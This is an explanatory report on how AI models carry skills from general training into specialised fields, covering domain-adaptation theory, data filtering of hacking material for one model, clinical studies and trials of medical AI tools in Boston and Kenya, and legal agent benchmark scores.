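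Findings about model size also differ across other fields. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) found that the most helpful pretraining data benefited larger models more, as in the Python experiments. For images, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pretraining data mattered most, followed by model size, and that fine-tuning data had a fairly modest effect. The Python constants are therefore not a sound basis for calculating how many patients' data a medical model needs.

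Longpre and colleagues more recently estimated when broad pretraining stops helping by comparing models trained from scratch on one language with models that started from a multilingual one. The models with a multilingual start did better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few professional fields have nearly that much data. A million clinic letters of 300 words each come to about 0.4 billion tokens, so a clinic would normally do better to start from a general model.

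The advice in the 2021 paper is probably more useful for a particular field than its constants. An organization can fine-tune a model on 1% of its data, then on 10%, and see how quickly the results improve before paying to collect more.

### Why a high score at home guarantees little

Data savings say nothing directly about how often a model will be wrong in a new place. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper limit on that error in 2010. For a model $h$ trained on a source domain $S$ and used in a target domain $T$,

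$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The error in the new domain, $\epsilon_T$, is at most the error in the old one, $\epsilon_S$, plus two terms, $d$ and $\lambda$. Two rules that this kind of model could learn may disagree with each other more often in one domain than in the other, and *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) defines $d$ as the largest such difference for any pair of rules. The best joint error, $\lambda$, is the lowest total error that any single rule could achieve across both domains.

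The proof compares $h$ with the best joint rule, $h^*$. In the new domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in the old domain is at most the sum of their error rates there, and it can rise by at most $d$ in the new domain. Adding $h^*$'s error rate in the new domain to this maximum disagreement rate gives the limit on $h$'s error rate there.

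Suppose a model that reads X-rays is wrong 2% of the time at the hospital where it was trained, and that $d$ is 30% and $\lambda$ is 3% for a second hospital. Its error at the second hospital is then guaranteed to be at most 35%. Halving the error at the first hospital lowers this limit only to 34%. The model might still do very well at the second hospital, because the limit is a worst case. But its score at the first hospital is almost no help in ruling out a bad result.

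One can estimate $d$ from unlabelled cases, such as X-rays that nobody has read yet. The best joint error is harder to estimate, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that doing so usually takes at least some labelled cases from the new domain. If this error is large, no single rule works well in both domains, and more training data from the old one cannot help. Developers therefore usually need some labelled field data to find out whether the model needs more.

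Pretraining can reduce all three terms. *UDALM* (2021) explains the theorem in terms of features: a model should transfer well if it has low error in its original domain and its features make the two domains look alike. Broad pretraining could plausibly produce such features. However, the theorem is not much use for calculating a guarantee for today's largest models. They are so flexible that, for any two domains, some pair of rules they could learn will probably behave very differently in one than in the other, which pushes $d$ towards 1 and makes the guarantee worthless.

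### A model trained with less hacking data

A Chinese company, Moonshot, recently ran an unusual test of what happens when a developer takes domain data away. Before releasing its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from part of the training and kept general coding tasks. Its purpose was to limit misuse, since anyone can download the model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

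| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had traced the growth in hacking ability to security-related text and security tasks in its training. If those had been the main cause, removing both should have raised the failure rate by much more than 9.5 points. Most of the improvement seems to have come from general practice at coding and long tasks, or from relevant material that the filter missed.

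The comparison with K3 does not isolate the effect of general skill. Moonshot's post on the Kimi site describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains, so a great deal changed besides the security data. Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro is better, but the released version still had some knowledge of computer security. According to Maier's summary, the company removed data from reinforcement learning and from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The released model therefore had less practice at hacking and saw less text about it late in training, but K3's original pretraining presumably still included the internet's material on computer security.

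The score also counts a task as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts. If the attempts were independent, the released model's success rate on a single attempt could be as low as 43% ($1 - 0.19^{1/3}$), so the test shows more about what the model can do than how reliably it does it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides outside evidence that the ability is real, reporting that the released model matches a leading closed model from June on three simulated networks.

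This is good evidence that a general skill can replace much of the specialized practice in a neighbouring field. But it is close to a best case, because hacking uses the same programs and tools as ordinary coding and gives immediate feedback on whether an attempt has worked, which medical treatment rarely does.

### When transfer fails

Transfer can fail because the inputs are unfamiliar, as the pathology reports were for the Finnish model. Further pretraining on unlabeled text often fixes this. Transfer can also fail when a familiar input calls for a different answer. For example, two hospitals may have different rules about which patients to refer, so the right decision for the same patient depends on the hospital. This is what a large best joint error means when the model isn't told which hospital it is working for. More text from elsewhere doesn't help here, but one sentence in the prompt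 stating the local rule may be enough. A third problem arises when a condition is more or less common in the new domain, because a model can recognize every case as well as before and still give the wrong probabilities.

Pretraining can also fail less obviously, when it teaches a model to ignore something the new task needs. In the ECG study, Li and colleagues tested this by pretraining models on the same records but with different training tasks. Some models learned to recognize six expert-labelled diagnoses. Others learned without labels, by filling in hidden parts of a recording or by recognizing which pieces came from the same patient. The researchers then froze the models and trained only a simple final layer for each new task, so the results depended mainly on the features learned in pretraining.

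On clinical tasks unlike the six diagnoses, the models trained without labels generally did better. Li and colleagues calculated an exponent for each combination of model and task to measure how much improvement in the original domain carried over. The exponent for training without labels was up to 7.6 times as large as the exponent for training with labels. For illustration, halving the avoidable error in the original domain would cut the avoidable error on a new task by 7% with an exponent of 0.1 and by 41% with an exponent of 0.76.

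Making the label-trained models bigger did not reliably help. For predicting a patient's sex or risk of death, the best use of computing power was a tiny label-trained transformer, with fewer than 100,000 parameters, and a larger dataset. Training a model only to separate six diagnoses does little to make it retain other information in the recording, and its score on those diagnoses doesn't show what it has discarded.

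## Medical exams, real patients and working clinics

Researchers have tested language models at nearly every stage from licensing exams to patient recovery. In the early stages, the model gets a complete description of the case, while in the later ones someone has to get the facts from a patient and someone has to act on the answer. Comparing the stages gives some idea of how many failures come from missing medical knowledge and how many from interaction and workflow.

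### Exam scores and what they leave out

The best current models beat human experts on the best-known exam questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave fourteen models 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Qwen 3.7 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got 94.7% right, compared with 87% for human experts and a pass mark of about 60%. But on questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the same two models scored 83.8%, compared with 90% for human experts.

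All these questions were multiple choice. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices and had twelve of the models write their own answers, mean accuracy on three sets of questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of this drop probably has little to do with medicine, because some questions have several defensible answers when no choices are given. Doctors would presumably score lower too. But patients don't come with answer choices, so the open-ended version is closer to what a model would have to do in a clinic.

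The models may also have seen these public questions in training. To check, the researchers showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models managed this for about a quarter of the questions, and models generally did better on the questions they could reconstruct. For every model, though, the largest group was questions it answered correctly but could not reconstruct. Memory of the test therefore doesn't explain most of the score, and the best models seem to know a great deal of medicine.

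An exam question also leaves out most of a doctor's work. Its author has already decided which symptoms and test results matter and made sure that one answer is best. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability people use it to measure. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that licensing exams have little construct validity as tests of whether a model can safely assess new patients by itself. They cite a review of 519 evaluations of language models in medicine up to early 2024, which found that only 5% used data from real patient care. A later review of 4,609 studies found only 19 randomized trials that followed real care as it happened.

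### Real cases on paper

The strongest evidence in the models' favour comes from a hospital emergency department. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) used 79 cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, and two attending physicians (senior doctors) each listed likely diagnoses from the information available at three points in the visit. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who had written them, and could seldom tell. The table gives the share of cases in which the list included the right diagnosis or something very close.

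| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| First assessment by a doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

*Science* published the study in April 2026 with 76 cases. The medical reference service epocrates gives the new triage figures as 67.1% for the model and 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. That is 51 cases for the model and 42 for the better physician, a difference of only nine patients. Even so, a general-purpose model did at least as well as two experienced doctors on real and often incomplete records.

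The test suited the model in one respect, because both it and the physicians worked from the written record. The physicians could not observe patients at the bedside, and hospital staff had already chosen what to ask and write down. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and point out that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs immediate treatment and where to send each patient.

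They also compared generations of models. On five written cases about what to do next for a patient, an early version of o1 scored 86%, GPT-4 scored 42%, and physicians with their usual reference sources scored 34%. o1 also did better than GPT-4o in the emergency cases, which matters because several of the studies described below used GPT-4o.

Sivanathan and colleagues describe a larger comparison, in which an autonomous primary care system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters. That figure covers only cases in which the system's confidence passed a preset threshold, and agreement was 87% in the cases it screened out. Such a filter is reasonable if a doctor takes over the screened-out cases, but the 96.3% figure overstates agreement across all patients.

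AI systems do much worse on harder cases. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems through their public apps, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, mostly bone and joint problems with an X-ray or scan. Each case contained something that experienced clinicians expected to mislead a model. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and nineteen physicians checked the grades. Only 47 of 224 answers passed (21%), and no system passed more than eight cases.

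The systems often stopped after finding one abnormality. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed a second fracture. In the only case without an image, six of the seven recommended tests for serious disease, although the text contained a harmless explanation for the symptoms. When a system failed a case, its answer never included a statement of uncertainty or a request for a better image.

The team picked the cases for their difficulty, so the 21% is not a success rate for everyday cases. No doctors took the test for comparison, and each system got a single attempt. The results also depended on the question format. Six of the scenarios appeared as both multiple-choice and open questions, and in 16 of 42 comparisons a system passed one version and failed the other.

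Every system received the image and the case notes, so the failures came from the systems themselves and not from information lost in conversation. They look more like a lack of skill than a lack of facts, since a model can correctly describe a fractured hip and still miss one in an image. Sharma and colleagues think the information that would fix most of these errors exists only in experts' judgments about individual hard cases, not in guidelines or exam questions. If they are right, training on more medical text won't help much.

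### When members of the public ask

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health describe the case themselves, without a nurse to write it up first. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) studied this situation by giving 1,298 people in the UK up to two of ten invented scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each person named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three randomly assigned groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

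When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. If a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

The relevant condition dropped out of the process at two points:

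| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop, which averaged about 26 points, came mainly from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of what the model needed. Seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would normally have asked for the missing details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

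The second drop was at least 34 points. The models' replies contained an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than choosing at random from the model's suggestions. The right answer was often in the replies, but people had no good way to recognize it.

The models also caused part of the problem. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

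On the separate question of what to do once the condition is named, the models picked the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases, even with the full scenario. People got it right about 43% of the time, with or without a model. Perfect communication between people and models would still have left people wrong in more than four cases out of ten, so most of the shortfall came from the models' own errors. A newer model may well do better, given how much o1 improved on GPT-4 in choosing the next step.

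Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They selected 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The scores differ because an exam question already contains the details that people left out, and nobody has to pick the right suggestion out of a conversation.

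The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, much more often than real people did. The researchers ran ten simulated conversations for each pairing of a model with a scenario. In 26 of the 30 pairings, the simulated patient chose the right course of action in all ten conversations or in none, whereas real people varied a good deal. Simulated patients and real people also did well at naming conditions in different scenarios. A model with the whole script in its input probably describes symptoms in a way that suits another model, and recognizes good advice more easily than a person does. Simulated patients, at least of this kind, may therefore be a poor substitute for field experience.

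The participants were healthy people playing patients, so they lacked the fear and bodily sensations of a real patient. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether their users will benefit.

A better model would reduce the first drop only if it asked for the missing information. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, which suggests that models often don't. When the testers provided only 20% of the patient's history, models recognized that they could not yet decide in only 13.8% of replies, compared with 5.2% when they had the full history.

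### A model that takes the history

Developers can also make a model ask questions. Google built a system called AMIE to interview patients, and *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it with real patients at a primary care clinic of the same Boston hospital. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rather than give the model extra medical training, Google wrote instructions that take it through five phases of an interview while it keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information. Before giving an opinion, AMIE summarizes its understanding so that the patient can correct it. The developers refined the system using feedback from clinicians and practice conversations with simulated patients.

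Between April and November 2025, 100 patients had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each conversation live, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm, if the patient became very distressed or if the patient asked. No physician had to stop a conversation, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out a stop rate as high as 3% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Physicians stepped in with a comment three times, once to correct AMIE for describing a past operation as a future one.

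Of the 100 patients, 98 attended their appointments. Eight weeks later, physicians determined each patient's final diagnosis from their records. That diagnosis was first on AMIE's list for 56% of patients, among the first three for 75%, and among the first seven for 90%.

These figures probably overstate AMIE's accuracy somewhat. For 52 of the patients, the final diagnosis rested on clinicians' judgment, without a confirming test. The clinic also sent AMIE's list to the treating clinician before the appointment, so some of the agreement may reflect AMIE's influence. Accuracy was still high for the 46 patients with a confirming test, though slightly lower than for the rest.

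Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the treating clinicians, without knowing which were which. They rated the two about equally on diagnosis and on the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Local experience would probably matter most for these two qualities. In Google's account of the study, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) mention the clinicians' experience of the clinic as one possible reason. They also note that AMIE could not see the patients' medical records or examine anyone. The study can't separate these explanations, but repeating it with AMIE given access to the records would show how much of the difference remained.

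The patients were also easier cases than average. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients, mental health complaints, people whose primary language wasn't English and people without a computer. Even so, two patients turned out to want help with something other than the complaint on their booking, and the study had to exclude them.

Several of the problems were operational rather than medical. System failures prevented five people from finishing. After 50 conversations, replies had become so slow that the team switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before seeing the patient.

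AMIE seems to have largely solved the problem of missing information, at least for cooperative patients with one complaint. The study did not test whether patients can recognize good advice, because a clinician made the decisions.

### A second reader in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if all seems well, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but may overrule it.

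NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that an officer named Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever just had a cold. She then saw a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The model's general knowledge was useful because she could examine the child in person.

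*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to fifteen of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

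The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%, so they were still common. The graders worked from written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the apparent improvement may be better record-keeping. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered.

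In the first month, Penda trained clinicians to use the tool but did little to make sure they acted on its alerts. Treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, which could easily have been chance. Clinicians who saw the alerts left serious concerns unresolved almost as often as colleagues whose alerts the system recorded but did not show.

Penda learned several things from trying the tool in its clinics:

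- If the tool checked the notes only when a patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy, it was too late, because the officer had usually explained the plan already and found it awkward to change.
- Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicines, so no alert could arrive in time.
- When many clinicians used the tool at once, it became too slow, which testing before the launch had not revealed.
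- Some alerts asked for tests that the clinics didn't have.

Penda rewrote the instructions and code and cut response times to under three seconds. It also appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached individual clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors roughly tripled, to 12.7%.

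The model's weights were the same when the effect was weak early on and when it was stronger later. Field experience was clearly necessary, but it changed the instructions, the software and the clinicians' habits. The clinicians also seem to have learned from the model. Over the study, the share of AI-group visits in which the first check of some part of the notes produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

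Pretraining did save Penda from writing a set of rules for each complaint, because GPT-4o could cover any of them. Penda's earlier tool, built from decision trees in 2019 and 2020, covered only some common conditions. Along with other improvements, it helped raise Penda's adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year of its introduction.

### What happened to the patients

A randomized trial then tested whether the tool helped patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports on 103 clinical officers at sixteen Penda clinics, 52 of whom had the tool, which again used GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned hospital referral, a missed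 diagnosis or a death.

The notes improved again. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that the recorded treatment plan was appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool as without it. The gains in diagnoses and in the completeness of notes were similar. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and for 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

The tool looks slightly worse on these raw figures. The trial's main analysis adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, and it gave an odds ratio of 0.77, so the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. Both results can be correct because the trial randomized officers, not patients, and the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers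 were 90 and 585.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate in both clinics, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because most patients treated with it come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Something similar probably happened in Kenya. A few officers with an unusually large number of failures could have had the same effect, since the raw rates count every patient equally, while the adjusted analysis allows for differences between officers.

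The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but it is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues put the effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large harm is therefore unlikely, but it is unclear whether the tool helps. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. Bilal Mateen, one of them, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

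The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and judged the model's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. It found the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in about 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were justified in only 28.4% of cases.

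More medical knowledge would therefore have done little for these alerts. Flawless advice would have improved on at most about 8% of them, whereas officers followed about 80% only in part or not at all. This comparison leaves out problems the model failed to flag, some of which a stronger model might catch. But a stronger model can also be too slow. Penda chose GPT-4o for the first study, even though reasoning models were more accurate on hard questions, because the reasoning models' answers would have arrived too late in the visit.

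Better use of the tool might not have changed the outcome much either. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure in the two weeks, and whether the others recovered depended partly on things outside the clinic, such as whether they took their medicines. The better-written plans also didn't clearly change the treatments that the trial checked separately. Officers in both groups prescribed antibiotics about as appropriately to patients with fevers and started treatment for new cases of high blood pressure at similar rates.

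Getting clinicians to follow more alerts also carries a risk. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a separate safety study in sixteen Kenyan clinics, in which the model made a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of visits. Most often it suggested an unsuitable medicine or left out an important possible diagnosis. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, although the follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Coaching like Penda's, which made its tool more effective, could also make clinicians more likely to accept the tool's mistakes, unless it teaches them to tell good alerts from bad ones.

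## Bar exam scores and finished legal work

Testing whether a model can finish a job is easier in law than in medicine. In the Kenyan clinics, a busy officer still had to act on good advice, and nearly all the patients avoided treatment failure with or without it. Much of a lawyer's work results in a document, which a grader can compare with the file it was based on.

### The top-10% claim

In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test that most US states use. The company estimated that this score was in the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored in the bottom 10%.

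Eric Martínez checked the percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He found that it fitted figures from February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many people who sit in February have already failed in July, and they score well below the usual candidates. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile against other groups:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| July test takers | below 69th | about 48th |
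| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

He reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how OpenAI had arrived at the essay score, so the essay percentiles are the least certain. Even so, GPT-4's score of 298 was a pass in every state that used the exam, so it had enough legal knowledge to qualify. It did worst relative to people on the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's work than the multiple-choice questions.

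In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the bar exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills that are hard to test in a standardized format. Language models are especially good at retrieving and applying memorized information, so the exam has low construct validity as a test of whether a model can practise law. This objection would hold even if GPT-4 really had scored in the top 10%. A human candidate's score is better evidence of ability because, as with doctors, the candidate has normally also had years of training.

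### From exam questions to client files

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026 to test longer pieces of work. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, describe more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas. Each task has the same parts:

1. The agent gets an instruction of about fifty words, written as a partner would write to an associate (a junior lawyer).
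2. It also gets a client file that holds everything it needs, mixed with emails, templates and documents that may be irrelevant.
3. It has to produce a finished piece of work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract.
4. An AI judge checks the work against a rubric of yes-or-no criteria written by experts. The benchmark has over 75,000 criteria, or about 62 per task.

In one example, a buyer wants to acquire a fictional software company for $458 million. The agent has to read the company's contracts, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The file includes eight important contracts. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues, with four to nine for each issue. Some criteria are simple, such as noticing that one licence stops being exclusive after a sale. Others require the agent to add up the financial exposure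 or reconcile contracts that define a change of control differently.

A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion, and the all-pass rate is the share of tasks completed. This rule greatly affects the scores. Harvey (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.7% on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's earlier test of shorter tasks, and 2.5% on LAB.

LAB still leaves out the client, who may not know which facts matter and may hide some that do. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this earlier stage, the consultation, under Chinese law, using clients whose accounts are vague, emotional or incomplete. For example, a client might say that someone defrauded her when the facts don't meet the legal definition of fraud. Models earn points in these consultations for asking about decisive facts that the client left out. None of the ten models did well on the benchmark as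 a whole, which also covers case analysis and drafting. The difficulty resembles the one Bean and colleagues found when members of the public described symptoms to chatbots.

### Scores since May 2026

Harvey ran the first tests on private tasks similar to the public ones. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had the best all-pass rate, at 7.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 2.1%. Two weeks later, Harvey (2026) announced a record 13.3% for Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Launches With Legal AI Breakthroughs* (Dicki, 2026) gives 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, which came between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. In July, Harvey (2026) reported 11.7% for Claude Opus 5.

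By September, Harvey was referring readers to two outside testers, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, for full results. Both use 120 private tasks from Harvey. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) keeps Harvey's software and grading method, with some fixes, and averages the verdicts of two AI judges. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* is a separate implementation with three judges. It gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, meaning a false statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. The two testers' scores are not comparable with each other, and these changes also make it unsafe to compare them with Harvey's earlier figures.

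| Version of LAB | Highest score | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, May to July 2026 | 13.3% (Claude Fable 5) | not tested | not tested |
| Vals AI 1.1, November 2026 | 27.1% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 16.3% | 5.0% |
| Artificial Analysis 1.1 | 20.8% (Astra for Law 6.2) | 15.0% | 7.2% |

The 13.3% and 27.1% in the first column of scores can't be read as a rise, because scores depend heavily on the set-up. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 11.7% on Harvey's private tasks, 17.8% in Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, and 23.6% when Anthropic ran the public tasks with its own software.

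Score changes within a single version of the benchmark are better evidence. Between GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the score rose from 7.1% to 16.3% on the Vals AI version and from 8.6% to 15.0% on the Artificial Analysis version. Both set-ups show that the model got much better at finishing legal work in about two months. Small gaps between scores mean little, because with 120 tasks, a score of 27% has a standard error of about four points. The top five models on the Vals AI version range from 23.3% to 27.1% and could easily be equally good.

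Astra for Law combines OpenAI's most powerful model with settings, tools and context for legal work (OpenAI, *Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026). Its 5.8-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra amounts to about seven tasks. It also has a built-in legal search index, so part of the lead may come from better access to legal sources.

Claude Fable 5.2 did surprisingly badly for one of the strongest general models available. Artificial Analysis counted 0.75 material hallucinations per task for it, against 0.06 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Hallucinations can't be the whole explanation, because Vals AI has no such rule about them and the gap there is wider. Meta's Muse Ember scored 25.0% on the same version and cost 12 cents per task, compared with $19.37 for Fable 5.2. It seems unlikely that Muse Ember knows five times as much law, so something other than legal knowledge must account for much of the difference.

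Working habits are one possible explanation. In a May study of the steps agents took, Grupen and colleagues found that agents that checked a draft and then revised it had all-pass rates 1.5 points higher on average, while those that skipped checking and revision did 1.2 points worse. These differences are large relative to the best score of 7.1%, but they are correlations, and stronger models may simply revise more. Partners teach associates the same habits by sending their drafts back. A model might learn them in post-training instead, and Harvey has already post-trained an open-weight model for long legal tasks.

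### Why 94% can mean 2%, or 12%

The low all-pass rates conceal work that is mostly right. If a task has 62 criteria and a model meets each with probability 0.94, independently of the rest, it will meet all of them with probability

$$0.94^{62} \approx 0.02.$$

The hypothetical model would fully complete about one task in fifty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports both figures for a real model on Harvey's private tasks. Opus 5 met 94.1% of criteria and completed 11.7% of tasks. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed 2.3% of tasks, about a fifth as many.

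Some of the difference comes from variation in rubric length. Anthropic found that the public tasks have between 23 and 194 criteria, with a median of 56. If errors were independent, a model that met each criterion 94.1% of the time would complete 25% of tasks with 23 criteria and almost none with 194. But this variation probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If half the tasks had 40 criteria and half had 84, which keeps the average at 62, the same model would still complete under 5% of them.

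The rest suggests that errors cluster, so a model that misses one criterion is more likely to miss others in the same task. This is expected with rubrics like the one for the software company, where overlooking a single contract clause can mean missing several criteria. But the clustering is far from complete. If the criteria within each of that memo's nine issues always passed or failed together, a model with a 94.1% chance on each issue would get all nine right 58% of the time (0.941⁹). The actual rate of 11.7% is what 35 independent criteria would give. The failures therefore look like a mixture of missed issues and scattered errors within issues the model found.

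Clustering also affects how many criteria the failed drafts miss. If the private rubrics are as long as the public ones, Opus 5 missed an average of 3.7 criteria per task. Since it missed none in 11.7% of tasks, it missed an average of about four in the others. A law firm can correct four small omissions in an hour, but if a draft omits an entire risk, someone may have to start the analysis again. The firm also can't tell in advance which drafts will meet every criterion.

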